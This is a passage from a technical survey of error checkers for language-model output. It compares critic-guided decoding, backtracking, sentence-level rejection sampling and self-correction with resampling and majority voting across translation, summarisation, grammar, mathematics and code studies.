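Protecting words improved TER by 0.65 points for German, 1.86 for Hindi and 1.44 for Marathi. The German translations were already good, and ordinary post-editing barely improved them. Most of the benefit for German came from preventing needless edits. Labels taken from the human corrections would have helped further in all three languages, so the checker's accuracy still limits the method.

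In this design, a miss does more harm than a false alarm, which is the reverse of the usual case. After a false alarm, the editor may still leave the correct word alone, but a miss forces the system to keep a wrong word even if the editor would have fixed it. Protecting words could also make a sentence less fluent. For example, if the editor replaces a German noun with one of a different gender, it may be unable to change the preceding article. A reader would notice this at once, but TER would count it as a small error.

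The method also needs a checker that can identify which text to change, and many languages have no such checker. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct translations from English into Sinhala. On literary texts, all three models made the translations worse on average. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma model they tested, raised TER from 24.98 to 25.85.

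They looked for a signal that would separate useful edits from needless ones. The model's confidence did not separate them, since it gave an average probability of 0.81 to words it changed correctly and 0.80 to words it changed needlessly. Across three sets of texts, there were two to five times as many needless edits as correct ones, though this count treats valid paraphrases as needless. External QE models did not solve the problem either. The best one, trained for the task, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.745 for finding translations that needed an edit, and two ready-made ones scored 0.58 and 0.45, both close to guessing.

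A much simpler penalty worked better than using the model's confidence. It lowered the probability of every word that did not appear near the same place in the original translation by a fixed factor. On the literary texts, the best setting only made the model copy the original, which brought TER back to 24.98. But on a set of poor Sinhala translations, where most human edits fixed real errors, ordinary post-editing lowered TER from 59.19 to 56.89, and the penalty lowered it further to 55.21. On Marathi, ordinary post-editing lowered TER from 22.93 to 22.24, and the penalty lowered it further to 21.73.

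The researchers suspect that inconsistent training data caused the failure on literary texts. About half of the human edits to these texts were purely stylistic, and editors could handle similar passages differently. Removing the stylistic edits from the training data did not help, perhaps because the remaining corrections were also inconsistent. Poor translations gave the models clearer errors to learn from, but the Marathi results show that models can also learn from edits to good translations if the edits follow a consistent pattern.

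## Checking and steering while the text is being written

Resampling and guided correction run the checker only on complete drafts. A system can instead run it during generation and deal with an error before later text builds on it. Language models tend to keep later sentences consistent with earlier ones, so one invented fact often leads to others. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) call this hallucination snowballing in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*. According to *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), snowballing happens faster in bigger models.

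Checking early can also save work. Suppose a text needs 20 sentences and each has a 90% chance of passing the checker, independently of the others. Only 12% of whole drafts pass, so accept/reject resampling takes about eight drafts, or 164 sentences, on average to get one that passes. Checking each sentence as it is written, and redrawing it if it fails, takes about 22 sentences on average.

The drawback of checking during writing is that unfinished text is harder to judge. In *DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a probe used a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer to a question was wrong. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.65 before the model wrote its answer and 0.87 afterwards. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.68 to 0.76. A phrase can also look wrong only because it is incomplete, as "located in New" does until "Zealand"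 follows.

The checker can raise a false alarm while the text is being written. Suppose a register lists two children, Anna and Ben, with the same mother and the same date of birth. The natural sentence is "Anna and Ben are twins", but the checker flags "twins" because the word isn't in the register.

### Weighting each next word

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, used a checker to adjust the probability of every next word. Their generator, a small model called BART-base, turned database entries into sentences. The checker, which they call a critic, estimates the probability that the text so far matches the data. By Bayes' rule,

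P(next word | text so far, data, match) ∝ P(match | text so far + next word, data) × P(next word | text so far, data)

The last factor is the generator's ordinary probability. In practice, the system adds logarithms and gives the critic a weight λ:

score = ln P(next word) + λ · ln P(match)

With λ = 0 the critic has no effect, and with λ = 1 the score follows Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose the generator gives "twins" a probability of 0.45 and "siblings" 0.15, while the critic gives them match probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The generator's ratio is 3 to 1 for "twins", and the critic's is 9 to 1 for "siblings". Since 9^0.5 = 3, the system writes "twins" if λ is below 0.5 and "siblings" if it is above. "Siblings" is true but less informative, so a critic that often causes such substitutions makes the text safer and duller, though not wrong.

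The critic scores only the generator's five most probable next tokens, so it can't introduce a word to which the generator gives a low probability. Its scores were also unreliable on the first few words, so the system raises λ in equal steps over the first five tokens.

The researchers trained the critics using the openings of correct texts as good examples. They made bad examples in several ways, such as replacing the last word with a random one or replacing a whole sentence. Two of the five critics learned from the generator's own output instead. Five experts then marked the faults in 100 texts from each version of the system, without knowing which version had produced them.

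| Version | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| Critic trained on replaced words | 30% | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Critic trained on replaced words and sentences | 29% | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| Critic trained on whole texts by the generator | 37% | 26% | 18% | 7% |

Fluency did not decline in this test and may have improved. A hundred texts are too few to be sure of differences this small, but an automatic entailment test on the full test set also showed a significant gain in accuracy for the critic trained on replaced words and sentences. The experts counted grammar errors and hard-to-read text as disfluencies, so they would not have marked a change from "twins" to "siblings".

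These results used a low weight, λ = 0.25, but on a second dataset, OpenDialKG, the researchers set λ to 1. The critic trained on replaced words raised the share of texts that passed the entailment test from 74.8% to 79.6%, but overlap with the human-written texts, measured by BLEU, fell from 11.7 to 9.7. The researchers read some of the output and saw no loss of quality. A high weight doesn't always lower BLEU. With the same weight, the critic trained on replaced words and sentences kept it at 11.9, but raised the pass rate only to 75.4%.

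### Critics for grammar correction

In *Improving Seq2Seq Grammatical Error Correction via Decoding Interventions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a critic steers a model that corrects grammar. The system subtracts a penalty from the logarithm of each candidate's probability:

score = ln P(next word) − λ · (1 − P(correct))

For the input "But there had no buyers", the generator scored "was" (−0.59) slightly higher than "were" (−0.91) after "But there". The critic gave them penalties of 0.8 and 0.3. With λ = 0.8, the scores became −1.23 and −1.15, so the system wrote "were".

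This formula limits the damage from a false alarm because the penalty can't exceed λ. With λ = 0.8, the critic can't overturn a preference stronger than e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. In Lango and Dušek's formula, a critic that gives a word a match probability near zero can overturn any preference.

Zhou and colleagues also change λ from word to word. It rises when the generator is uncertain and falls when the critic is.

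Their error-detecting critic made the corrections more reliable but less complete on all three English tests. On CoNLL-14, a set of texts by learners of English, the share of edits that were right rose from 76.1% to 78.6%, while the share of needed edits that the system made fell from 48.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that the critic misjudges some words when it is uncertain, so it sometimes penalises a good correction and the original mistake stays in the text. On a Chinese test, both measures improved.

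The critic also prevented needless edits, such as changing the correct sentence "Girls were first admitted to Hurlstone Agricultural High School in 1978" to begin with "The girls". But it did not help correct "ward of predators" to "ward off predators", probably because its training data did not contain that mistake. A second critic, the general language model GPT-2, led to the right correction. Using both critics gave the best overall score on all four tests. The study scored edits and did not measure fluency separately.

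### Going back after an error

A critic can only choose among the next words, and sometimes every next word is bad. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, give the example of a text about life with a dog. The summary begins "I live", and the most probable next word is "in". After "I live in" the model has to name a place, but the text doesn't mention one. Their method, CoBa, goes back, replaces "in" with "with" and arrives at "I live with my dog". It works as follows:

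1. Propose the next token.
2. Flag it if its probability is below a threshold, which is 0.2 for the Flan-T5 model. A stricter version also flags a token if its vector representation is far from that of every token in the source.
3. If the token has a flag, try another in the same position.
4. If no token passes, delete the one before it, rule it out in that position and look for a replacement.
5. If this takes more steps than ten times the maximum length of a summary, turn backtracking off and use greedy decoding.

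With moderate thresholds, fewer than 3% of summaries reached the limit in step 5.

The probability rule raises false alarms wherever a sentence could continue in many good ways. If six next words are equally suitable, none can have a probability above 17%, so the checker flags them all. In the twins example, the stricter version could flag "twins" as too far from the source and "siblings" as too improbable. The system would then delete "are" and might write "Anna and Ben were born on 4 May 2015". If the checker flagged that too, the system would delete more words. Each deletion takes time and moves the text away from the wording the generator rates most probable.

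On news articles from the Newsroom collection, CoBa raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary, from 0.765 with greedy decoding to 0.821. The stricter version raised it to 0.865. Overlap with the article's wording, measured by ROUGE-L, also rose from 0.131 to 0.138 with CoBa and 0.145 with the stricter version. This suggests that the summaries copied slightly more, as expected from a checker that favours words close to the source. The researchers compared the summaries with the articles and with reference summaries, but did not rate their fluency.

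CoBa's first rule may not work as well without a source text. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) split long answers into individual claims and checked them with Google Search. The generator's probabilities and entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words) were not reliably better than guessing at separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

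DSVD, the method of Guo and colleagues, accounts for delays in detecting errors. Its probe scores each new token, and if any of the last ten has an error probability above 50%, the system deletes those ten tokens. It then generates five continuations of 20 tokens each and keeps the one that best combines high probability with low error scores. In one example, it changes the location of Fullers Bridge from New Zealand to Australia.

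This design also limits repeated retreats. Each retreat deletes 10 tokens and adds 20, so the text always grows, and the original wording can be selected again if the alternatives are worse. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe added 5% to the time per token when there were no retreats and 20% when there were 10.

Guo and colleagues found small gains on long texts. They measured these with FActScore, which splits generated biographies into individual facts and checks each against known sources. The score rose from 32.6 to 33.3 for Llama-2, from 35.9 to 37.7 for Llama-3, and from 25.6 to 28.1 for Qwen2.5.

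A poor checker can make the output worse. When a cruder signal replaced the probe, the system backtracked whenever the second most probable token was at least 70% as probable as the first, which often happens when there are two good ways to continue. Llama-2's FActScore fell to 31.2, below its score without backtracking. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 37% to 47%, but the share of informative answers fell from 86% to 62.5%. With the trained probe, 56% of answers were truthful and 86% were informative. The main results do not include a measure of fluency.

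### Redrawing one sentence at a time

Li and colleagues' method, SHARS, checks a complete sentence before the generator moves on, which avoids the problem of half-finished phrases. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, describes the procedure in detail and gives the results:

1. Generate one sentence and split it into factual claims.
2. Run the checker on each claim.
3. If every claim passes, keep the sentence. If only some pass, have a language model write a new sentence from those claims. If none passes, discard the sentence and draw another.
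4. Continue from the text kept so far.
5. Stop when the generator ends the text, when the text reaches its maximum length, or when the checker has rejected N sentences in a row.

If the checker rejects the first N sentences, the system gives no answer. If this happens later, the reader gets a shorter text.

SHARS can use any checker. Li and colleagues chose one based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The checker turns each claim into questions, samples several answers to each and groups answers that mean the same thing. If a share p_i of the answers falls into group i, then

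semantic entropy = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The checker flags a claim if the average entropy over the claim's questions exceeds a threshold. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the checker misses the error.

A question with several right answers can cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm. If asked to name a novel by a certain author, a model may give a different correct answer each time. To reduce these false alarms, Li and colleagues wrote more specific questions and told the model to list all valid answers. On a set of biographies, these and other changes raised the checker's area under the ROC curve from 0.66 to 0.73, which is still fairly weak.

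The table shows results for biographies written by Qwen3-32B. Self-Endorse is an earlier method that checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

| Method | Prompts answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Share of facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, set to favour information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
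| SHARS, set to favour precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Deleting claims from a finished text could raise the share of supported facts, but not their number. The increase from 9.7 to 11.7 supported facts must therefore come from what the generator wrote after the system had rejected or repaired a sentence. The results don't show how much of the increase comes from less snowballing and how much from writing more sentences.

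The setting that favours precision gives up more than the third column shows. If the counts are averages over answered prompts, 100 prompts yield about 965 supported facts with greedy decoding, 1,087 with the first SHARS setting and 915 with the second.

Without the rewriting in step 3, the system discarded every sentence that contained a flagged claim. The share of prompts it answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%, while the share of supported facts rose only from 69.4% to 73.5%. Long sentences are the most likely to fail this rule, just as long drafts are when whole drafts are checked.

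False alarms are more likely to cut a text short when the checker repeats the same mistake across draws. Suppose the limit N is five and the checker wrongly flags 10% of correct sentences at random. The chance of five false alarms in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if the generator writes "twins" in 95% of its draws and the checker wrongly flags it every time, the chance is 77%.

To avoid such repetition, SHARS temporarily leaves a rejected sentence in the generator's context, so that the next sentence moves on to something else. The text then continues without mentioning that Anna and Ben are twins. The next sentence could also refer to the rejected one, which the reader never sees. For example, it could start with "She left the post two years later" when the rejected sentence introduced the post. Papernotes lists no measure of fluency that would detect this.

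SHARS needs roughly 10–50 times as much computation as greedy decoding, which is usually too much for a system that has to answer quickly. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) instead accept or reject short segments with a fixed number of tokens. These segments can end in the middle of a phrase, which brings back the problem of judging fragments such as "located in New".

The best sentence checker also depends on the kind of text. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a checker called LettuceDetect had an F1 score of 0.84 on answers based on supplied documents but 0.34 on biographies written without them. MiniCheck scored 0.47 on the answers and 0.78 on the biographies.

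### How small errors add up over a long text

Checking more often gives a biased checker more chances to affect the text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that even a small bias can build up until it dominates the result.

They start from an ideal checker of unfinished text. If every finished text is either acceptable or not, the checker scores a partial text by the probability that the generator would finish it acceptably. The system then picks each next word with a probability proportional to the generator's probability times this score, which is the product in Lango and Dušek's formula with λ = 1. This produces acceptable texts in the same proportions as the generator would. Accept/reject resampling of whole drafts with a perfect checker gives the same result, but can take exponentially more work.

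Suppose a generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. In acceptable strings, a and b should be equally common. The checker is right except that it overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, so the system chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

In a string of 100 letters, this bias adds an average of 2.4 a's to the expected 50, which is hard to notice because the number normally varies by about 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238 to the expected 5,000, while the normal variation is only about 50, so almost every string has more a's than an unbiased system would produce. The distortion grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length, until the biased and unbiased strings hardly overlap. A checker with the same bias that scored only complete strings would affect only the last letter.

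Every string in this example is still acceptable, so counting errors would not reveal a problem. A critic that scores plain words slightly higher could change the style of a long text in the same way. The proof applies to systems that choose words at random according to their scores. A system that always takes the top-scoring word, like Lango and Dušek's, can behave differently.

In a second example, the checker's score always comes one word late. The checker gives every possible next word the same score, so the score doesn't affect the choice. But it does show whether the previous word was good, which a system that can go back can use.

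Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, therefore backtracks at random. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half, which the proof requires. Otherwise it either adds a word or deletes the last one, with probabilities in proportion to these weights:

- **Adding a word:** the generator's probability for that word times the checker's score for the longer text.
- **Deleting the last word:** the checker's score for the current text.

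If the checker scores a partial text 10% too high, the weights for entering that text and for leaving it by deleting the last word are both 10% too high. These errors cancel in the long run, so an error in scoring a partial text doesn't affect which finished texts are most common.

VGB is guaranteed to come as close as desired to the ideal mix of texts if it has an exact check of the finished text and the scores of partial texts are off by no more than a fixed limit, such as a factor of two. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square if the algorithm is modified. Without an exact final check, the guarantee is weaker, but errors still don't compound in the same way. VGB can't correct false alarms in the final check. If that check wrongly rejects "twins", the word will be missing from the output.

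One test of VGB's effect on readability had a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, write 32-token English sentences without the letter e. The usual method bans any next token that contains an e, which can leave a sentence with no natural continuation. For example, "Most of" would normally be followed by "the". VGB can go back and change the start of the sentence. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of sentences and rated VGB's more coherent across a wide range of settings for how often it backtracks. A larger Qwen model also assigned them higher probability. Coherence is close to fluency, but no people rated the sentences.

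In another test, the same small model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB and word-by-word selection both returned only valid cases, but VGB's mix of lengths was closer to the correct one, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods were about equally accurate on the mix of data types. VGB's benefits mostly required more computation.

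## Resampling and correction compared on the same tasks

A second attempt often helps even without guidance from a checker, so comparing correction with a single draft overstates the benefit of correction. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) had a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, retry each program that failed its tests up to eight times. The share of tasks solved rose from 56.6% to 68.8% when the prompt included the failed program and the test output, and to 74.9% when the model was given only the original prompt again. The feedback seems to add 12 points when compared with a single draft, but the model solved 6 points fewer with it than with fresh drafts.

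A fair comparison gives both methods the same generator, checker, total computation and access to the right answer. A system that stops correcting as soon as its answer matches an answer key never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, but a system in real use has no answer key. For programming tasks, though, unit tests are often available before the program is written.

It is hard to match the computation used by resampling and correction, because counting drafts or generated tokens leaves out the reading that correction requires. In each round, the model has to read the old draft and the checker's comments before it writes anything. Correction can also take longer, because each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

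### Where the two methods cross over

This comparison uses the checker from the earlier worked examples (t = 0.9 and f = 0.15 for resampling, d = 0.85 and φ = 0.1 for correction) and the same break rate, b = 0.2. Each draft is treated as a single part that is either right or wrong.

When 80% of drafts are correct, the success formula gives resampling with no limit on draws an error rate of 4%. The error identity gives one correction pass an error rate of 4.6% even if every repair succeeds, because the checker misses errors in 3% of drafts and needless edits introduce errors in another 1.6%. When only 20% of drafts are correct, resampling has an error rate of 40%. Correction's error rate is 80.4% minus 68% times the repair success rate, which is lower than resampling's if more than about 59% of repairs succeed. In this case, correction also averages only 1.7 drafts and rewrites per task, compared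 with 3.3 drafts for resampling.

Replacing a flagged draft with a single independent redraw is itself a kind of correction, so it can be compared with a guided rewrite. If p is the share of drafts that are correct, a redraw has a repair success of p and a break rate of 1 − p. The table shows the repair success that one guided correction pass, with its break rate still at 0.2, needs to beat one redraw or unlimited redraws.

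| Correct drafts | Errors after one redraw | Repair success needed | Errors after unlimited redraws | Repair success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 0.80 | 4% | impossible |
| 50% | 31% | 0.46 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.18 | 40% | 0.59 |

Correction can beat resampling with a lower repair success rate on hard tasks, but repairs also usually succeed less often on those tasks, since the same model often writes both the drafts and the repairs. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that a code model's success rates for repairs and fresh drafts tended to rise and fall together, which made it hard to predict which method would do better.

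Correction can also exceed the accuracy limit of resampling. Suppose 20% of fresh drafts are correct, half of the rewrites of wrong drafts are correct, and the same checker tests both. A rewrite that passes is right 86% of the time, compared with 60% for a fresh draft that passes. This only works if the checker judges rewrites as reliably as first drafts.

### Correction against a majority vote

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared a majority vote, which draws several answers and returns the most common one, with seven other ways of using extra computation. The vote doesn't use an error detector, so the study tests whether a model should reconsider its answers or produce more of them, but not accept/reject resampling.

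The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, tested on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. One method, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer three times. Another, Reflexion, has the model judge its answer and try again if it finds the answer wrong. The smallest model judged every one of its answers correct, so Reflexion never retried with that model. Mirzaei therefore added a forced version that always does three rounds.

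To compare the methods at the same number of generated tokens, Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question and used them to calculate how accurate a vote would be at any token count. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a vote that used the same number of tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no sampling | 88.7% (90.1%) | 66.7% (67.9%) |
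| Self-Refine | 88.7% (92.3%) | 66.7% (73.0%) |
| Forced reflection | 87.3% (92.9%) | 63.3% (73.5%) |
| Model picks the best of eight | 90.7% (93.2%) | 71.3% (73.7%) |

Self-Refine and forced reflection were 3.6 to 10.1 points worse than the vote. Across all model sizes, no method was significantly better than the vote in any of 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was significantly worse. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after adjustment for all 36 tests.

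Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Its rewrites either left the answers unchanged or made as many correct answers wrong as they fixed. Voting did better because sampling more answers improved its accuracy, while adding rounds of criticism didn't improve Self-Refine's.

Letting the model pick among its own answers did less harm as the models grew. With the same eight answers, counting votes beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the smallest model and by 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, and the gaps for the largest could be chance. The gap shrank mainly because the largest model's choice agreed with the vote more often. When the choice and the vote disagreed and one was right, the model's choice was right at most a third of the time.

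The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer favoured the vote, which can still succeed when some of its answers are cut off. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered, the 7-billion-parameter model with Self-Refine trailed the vote by 4.5 points instead of 6.3, and the difference was no longer significant. Picking the best of eight scored 2.7 points higher than the vote on these questions, which were probably easier than average.

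In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model revises each solution until a revision leaves it unchanged, then starts a new one. A vote over the finished solutions decides the answer. They compared this with an ordinary vote at equal computation, counting what the model read and wrote, and found a measure that predicts which method does better.

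They also measured net repair, the number of answers that revision fixed minus the number it broke, as a share of all revisions. There was no separate checker, so every draft was revised, as it would be with a detector whose recall and false-alarm rate were both 1. Where net repair was above 0.25%, the method was more accurate than an ordinary vote by 1.3 points on average. Where it was negative, the method was 8.7 points less accurate. The correlation between net repair and the difference in accuracy was 0.76.

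Revision also reduced the number of votes. The two methods were about equal on three of five competition-level benchmarks, but ordinary voting scored up to 7.3 points higher on the other two because it could collect about six times as many votes. Revision was faster, though. On one set of problems run on a single GPU, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question to match the accuracy that voting reached in 176.5 seconds.

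### Hard problems and a trained checker

Correction did much better in a study of problems the generator rarely or never solved. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, gave Qwen3-8B two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. In 32 tries per problem, the model had solved the "Hard" problems less than 20% of the time and never solved the "Hardest" ones. A checker accepted or rejected each solution and explained what was wrong, and the generator rewrote rejected solutions for up to 20 rounds.

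Wu and Raghunathan compared r rounds of rewriting with best-of-n on r + 1 drafts. Best-of-n returned a draft that the checker accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. With the original generator, rewriting outperformed best-of-n. The comparison matched the number of solutions, so it did not count the extra computation needed to read old solutions and comments.

They also trained a better checker. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. So they showed one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solutions and trained a second copy to produce the same verdicts and comments without seeing those solutions. The training also rewarded correct verdicts.

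The trained checker raised final accuracy on the Hard set from 20.6% to 27.4%. It improved both rewriting and best-of-n for every generator tested. The untrained checker's scores had risen from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, similar to the over-optimisation described for best-of-n. When the two checkers accepted the same share of solutions, the ones the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

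Wu and Raghunathan also tested the effect of the checker's comments separately from that of its verdicts. They replaced the verdicts with perfectly accurate ones and varied only the comments. Compared with the baseline comment, "Your solution appears to be incorrect," the untrained checker's comments raised accuracy on the Hard set by 5.2 points, and the trained checker's comments raised it by another 3.2 points.

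Advice can therefore help even when the generator has already been told that its solution is wrong. But when the verdicts are perfect, the generator never rewrites a correct solution, so this experiment can't show how much harm the advice does after a false alarm.

### Fresh drafts against repairs in code

Code is convenient for comparing the methods because programmers write tests for it, and a failed test also gives some feedback. In an early comparison that allowed each method the same number of programs, Olausson and colleagues found that starting from many different drafts worked better than repeatedly repairing a few. On the APPS collection of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems with ten first drafts and one repair of each than with the same total number of programs, all fresh drafts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with fresh drafts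 alone.

Better feedback made a larger difference. When a stronger model explained the errors, repairing programs worked better than drafting new ones at every budget. When human programmers explained the errors to GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Verma varied the retry prompt to find out which part of the feedback matters. The placebo version included the failed program and no feedback beyond a statement that it was wrong. A second version added the test output, and a third also included an instruction to write a diagnosis before retrying. The table shows the share of 378 tasks solved within eight retries.

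| Model size (billion parameters) | Fresh drafts | Failed program only | With test output | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The test output made no significant difference compared with the placebo for any model. Seeing the failed program significantly hurt the performance of the two smaller models. The same tests served as both the checker and the ground truth, so false alarms and misses can't explain these results.

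After seeing their own failed program, the models wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh drafts. Verma calls this anchoring. Lengthening the prompt with solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length was not the cause.

Larger models seem to make better use of feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to four rounds of repair with five fresh drafts on the 164 HumanEval problems.

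| Model | Repair | Fresh drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The differences come to only four to six problems. The repairs used a temperature of 0 while the fresh drafts used 0.8, so feedback may not be the only reason for the differences.

Arimbur concludes that repair is more efficient because, with the 70-billion-parameter model, it used 112,000 tokens and fresh drafts used 231,000. However, the system drew all five fresh drafts even when the first one passed. If it had stopped at the first draft that passed, and fresh drafts had passed as often as first drafts did in the repair runs (83%), it would have needed fewer than 1.7 draws per problem, or roughly 80,000 tokens at most.

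### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how often the generator produces a correct draft. Mirzaei's largest model was right in 68–90% of its sampled answers, so there were usually plenty of correct answers to vote for. Wu and Raghunathan picked problems on which correct drafts were rare or absent, and drawing more drafts can't help if none of them is correct. One can check whether resampling could help by drawing a few dozen drafts for each task in a labelled sample and counting the tasks with at least one correct draft.

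A correct draft helps only if the checker selects it. In the programming contests of *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), at least one of eight drafts was correct about 54% of the time. The system chose a correct draft about 43% of the time with one verdict per draft and about 48% with eight. The remaining gap is a reason to use the checker's comments to rewrite drafts as well as its verdicts to rank them.

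A low success rate alone doesn't make correction the better choice. Wu and Raghunathan's problems were hard for a fairly capable model, while some of Verma's models were weak, and a weak model also makes poor repairs. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B initially solved 20% of the tasks, and it did 13.8 points worse when shown its failed programs than when writing fresh drafts. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which initially solved 71%, the drop was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance.

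Correction also works better when the error is local. In Arimbur's tests, the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong result. An undefined name may need a change to one line, but a wrong result can come from a wrong approach, and anchoring then keeps the model close to that approach. Bilal and colleagues saw large gains from revision in two tests, 7.0 and 14.5 points, because many drafts did not give the final answer in the required format. Only 37–41% of drafts used that format, compared with 98–100% after revision. Measuring repair success separately for each type of error would show when to repair an answer and when to draw a new one.

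Feedback helps only if it gives the generator information it didn't have. Models corrected most of the errors caught in Polat and colleagues' chemistry tests, where the checker supplied the right value, but few of the wrong additions that Sun and colleagues' probe flagged without giving the answer. On the competition mathematics problems in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its previous response, and independent samples did better than sequential retries. Verma's placebo, a bare statement that the draft is wrong, is a good test for any such system. If results don't fall when it replaces the comments, the comments aren't helping.

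Training can teach a model to use its earlier drafts. *PAG* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to check and correct its own answers. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers with one correction each beat a vote over uncorrected answers that used four times as much computation. Mirzaei tested the same base model without this training on questions from the same benchmark, and Self-Refine scored 6.3 points lower than a vote that used the same amount of computation.

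Wu and Raghunathan found that rewriting no longer had an advantage over best-of-n when they trained the generator only to get its first answer right, even though this generator started with higher accuracy. Rewriting outperformed best-of-n again after further training that included the checker's comments. A model's accuracy on first drafts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will use corrections.

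### Grammar, summaries and translation

In *Multi-Class Grammatical Error Detection for Correction*, Yuan, Taslimipoor and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of detector for both methods. They trained detectors to label each word of a learner's sentence as correct or wrong, or with a more specific error type. To guide correction, they trained the corrector to read these labels along with the sentence. To rerank, they took the ten most probable corrections from an ordinary corrector and kept the one whose edits agreed best with the labels.

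The table shows F0.5 scores. The corrector scored 49.80 without a detector.

| Number of labels | Guided | Reranked | Guided, perfect labels | Reranked, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.20 | 51.21 | 63.68 | 63.42 |
| 4 | 52.84 | 52.42 | 67.86 | 66.45 |
| 25 | 51.78 | 52.68 | 68.36 | 69.96 |
| 55 | 51.52 | 54.35 | 70.24 | 70.77 |

Guidance worked best with four labels, probably because the detector could assign them more reliably. Reranking worked best with 55 labels, which distinguish more finely between candidates. Neither method came close to its score with perfect labels, so the detector's accuracy limited both.

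The methods also worked well together. On a separate test set, guidance raised the score from 65.1 to 67.6, and reranking the guided corrector's output raised it to 70.6. However, the researchers did not match the compute used by the two methods, and current models are far stronger than those tested.

None of the studies covered here compares resampling with correction on summaries. Soetedjo and colleagues tested only selection. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) tests editing guided by a language-model critic, but compares the edited summaries only with the originals and another editor's output. The critic and the editor worked in separate sessions because editing succeeded far less often when they shared one.

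Some translation research also doesn't compare correction with resampling. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), most of the Qwen3 models improved their own translations if they could write 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning first. Without this reasoning, the models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters often left the translations no better or made them slightly worse. The experiment compares the revised translations only with the originals, so it can't show whether using the tokens for more drafts would have worked better.

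None of these comparisons between checker-guided correction and resampling measured fluency in addition to correctness. The closest is a translation study, *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), which used a checker to choose between translations but not to guide the rewriting. Qwen3-32B wrote 30 translations of each English text, either independently or in sequence. In the sequence, the model saw its earlier translations and the request "Please translate again for a better version." In both cases, the checker, a quality estimation metric called CometKiwi-XL, then selected the best of the 30.

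Human annotators compared the chosen translations in five languages. On average, those from the sequence were more fluent and had better style, while those drawn independently were more accurate. The results differed considerably between languages. The researchers suggest that the source text loses influence as the prompt fills with earlier translations.

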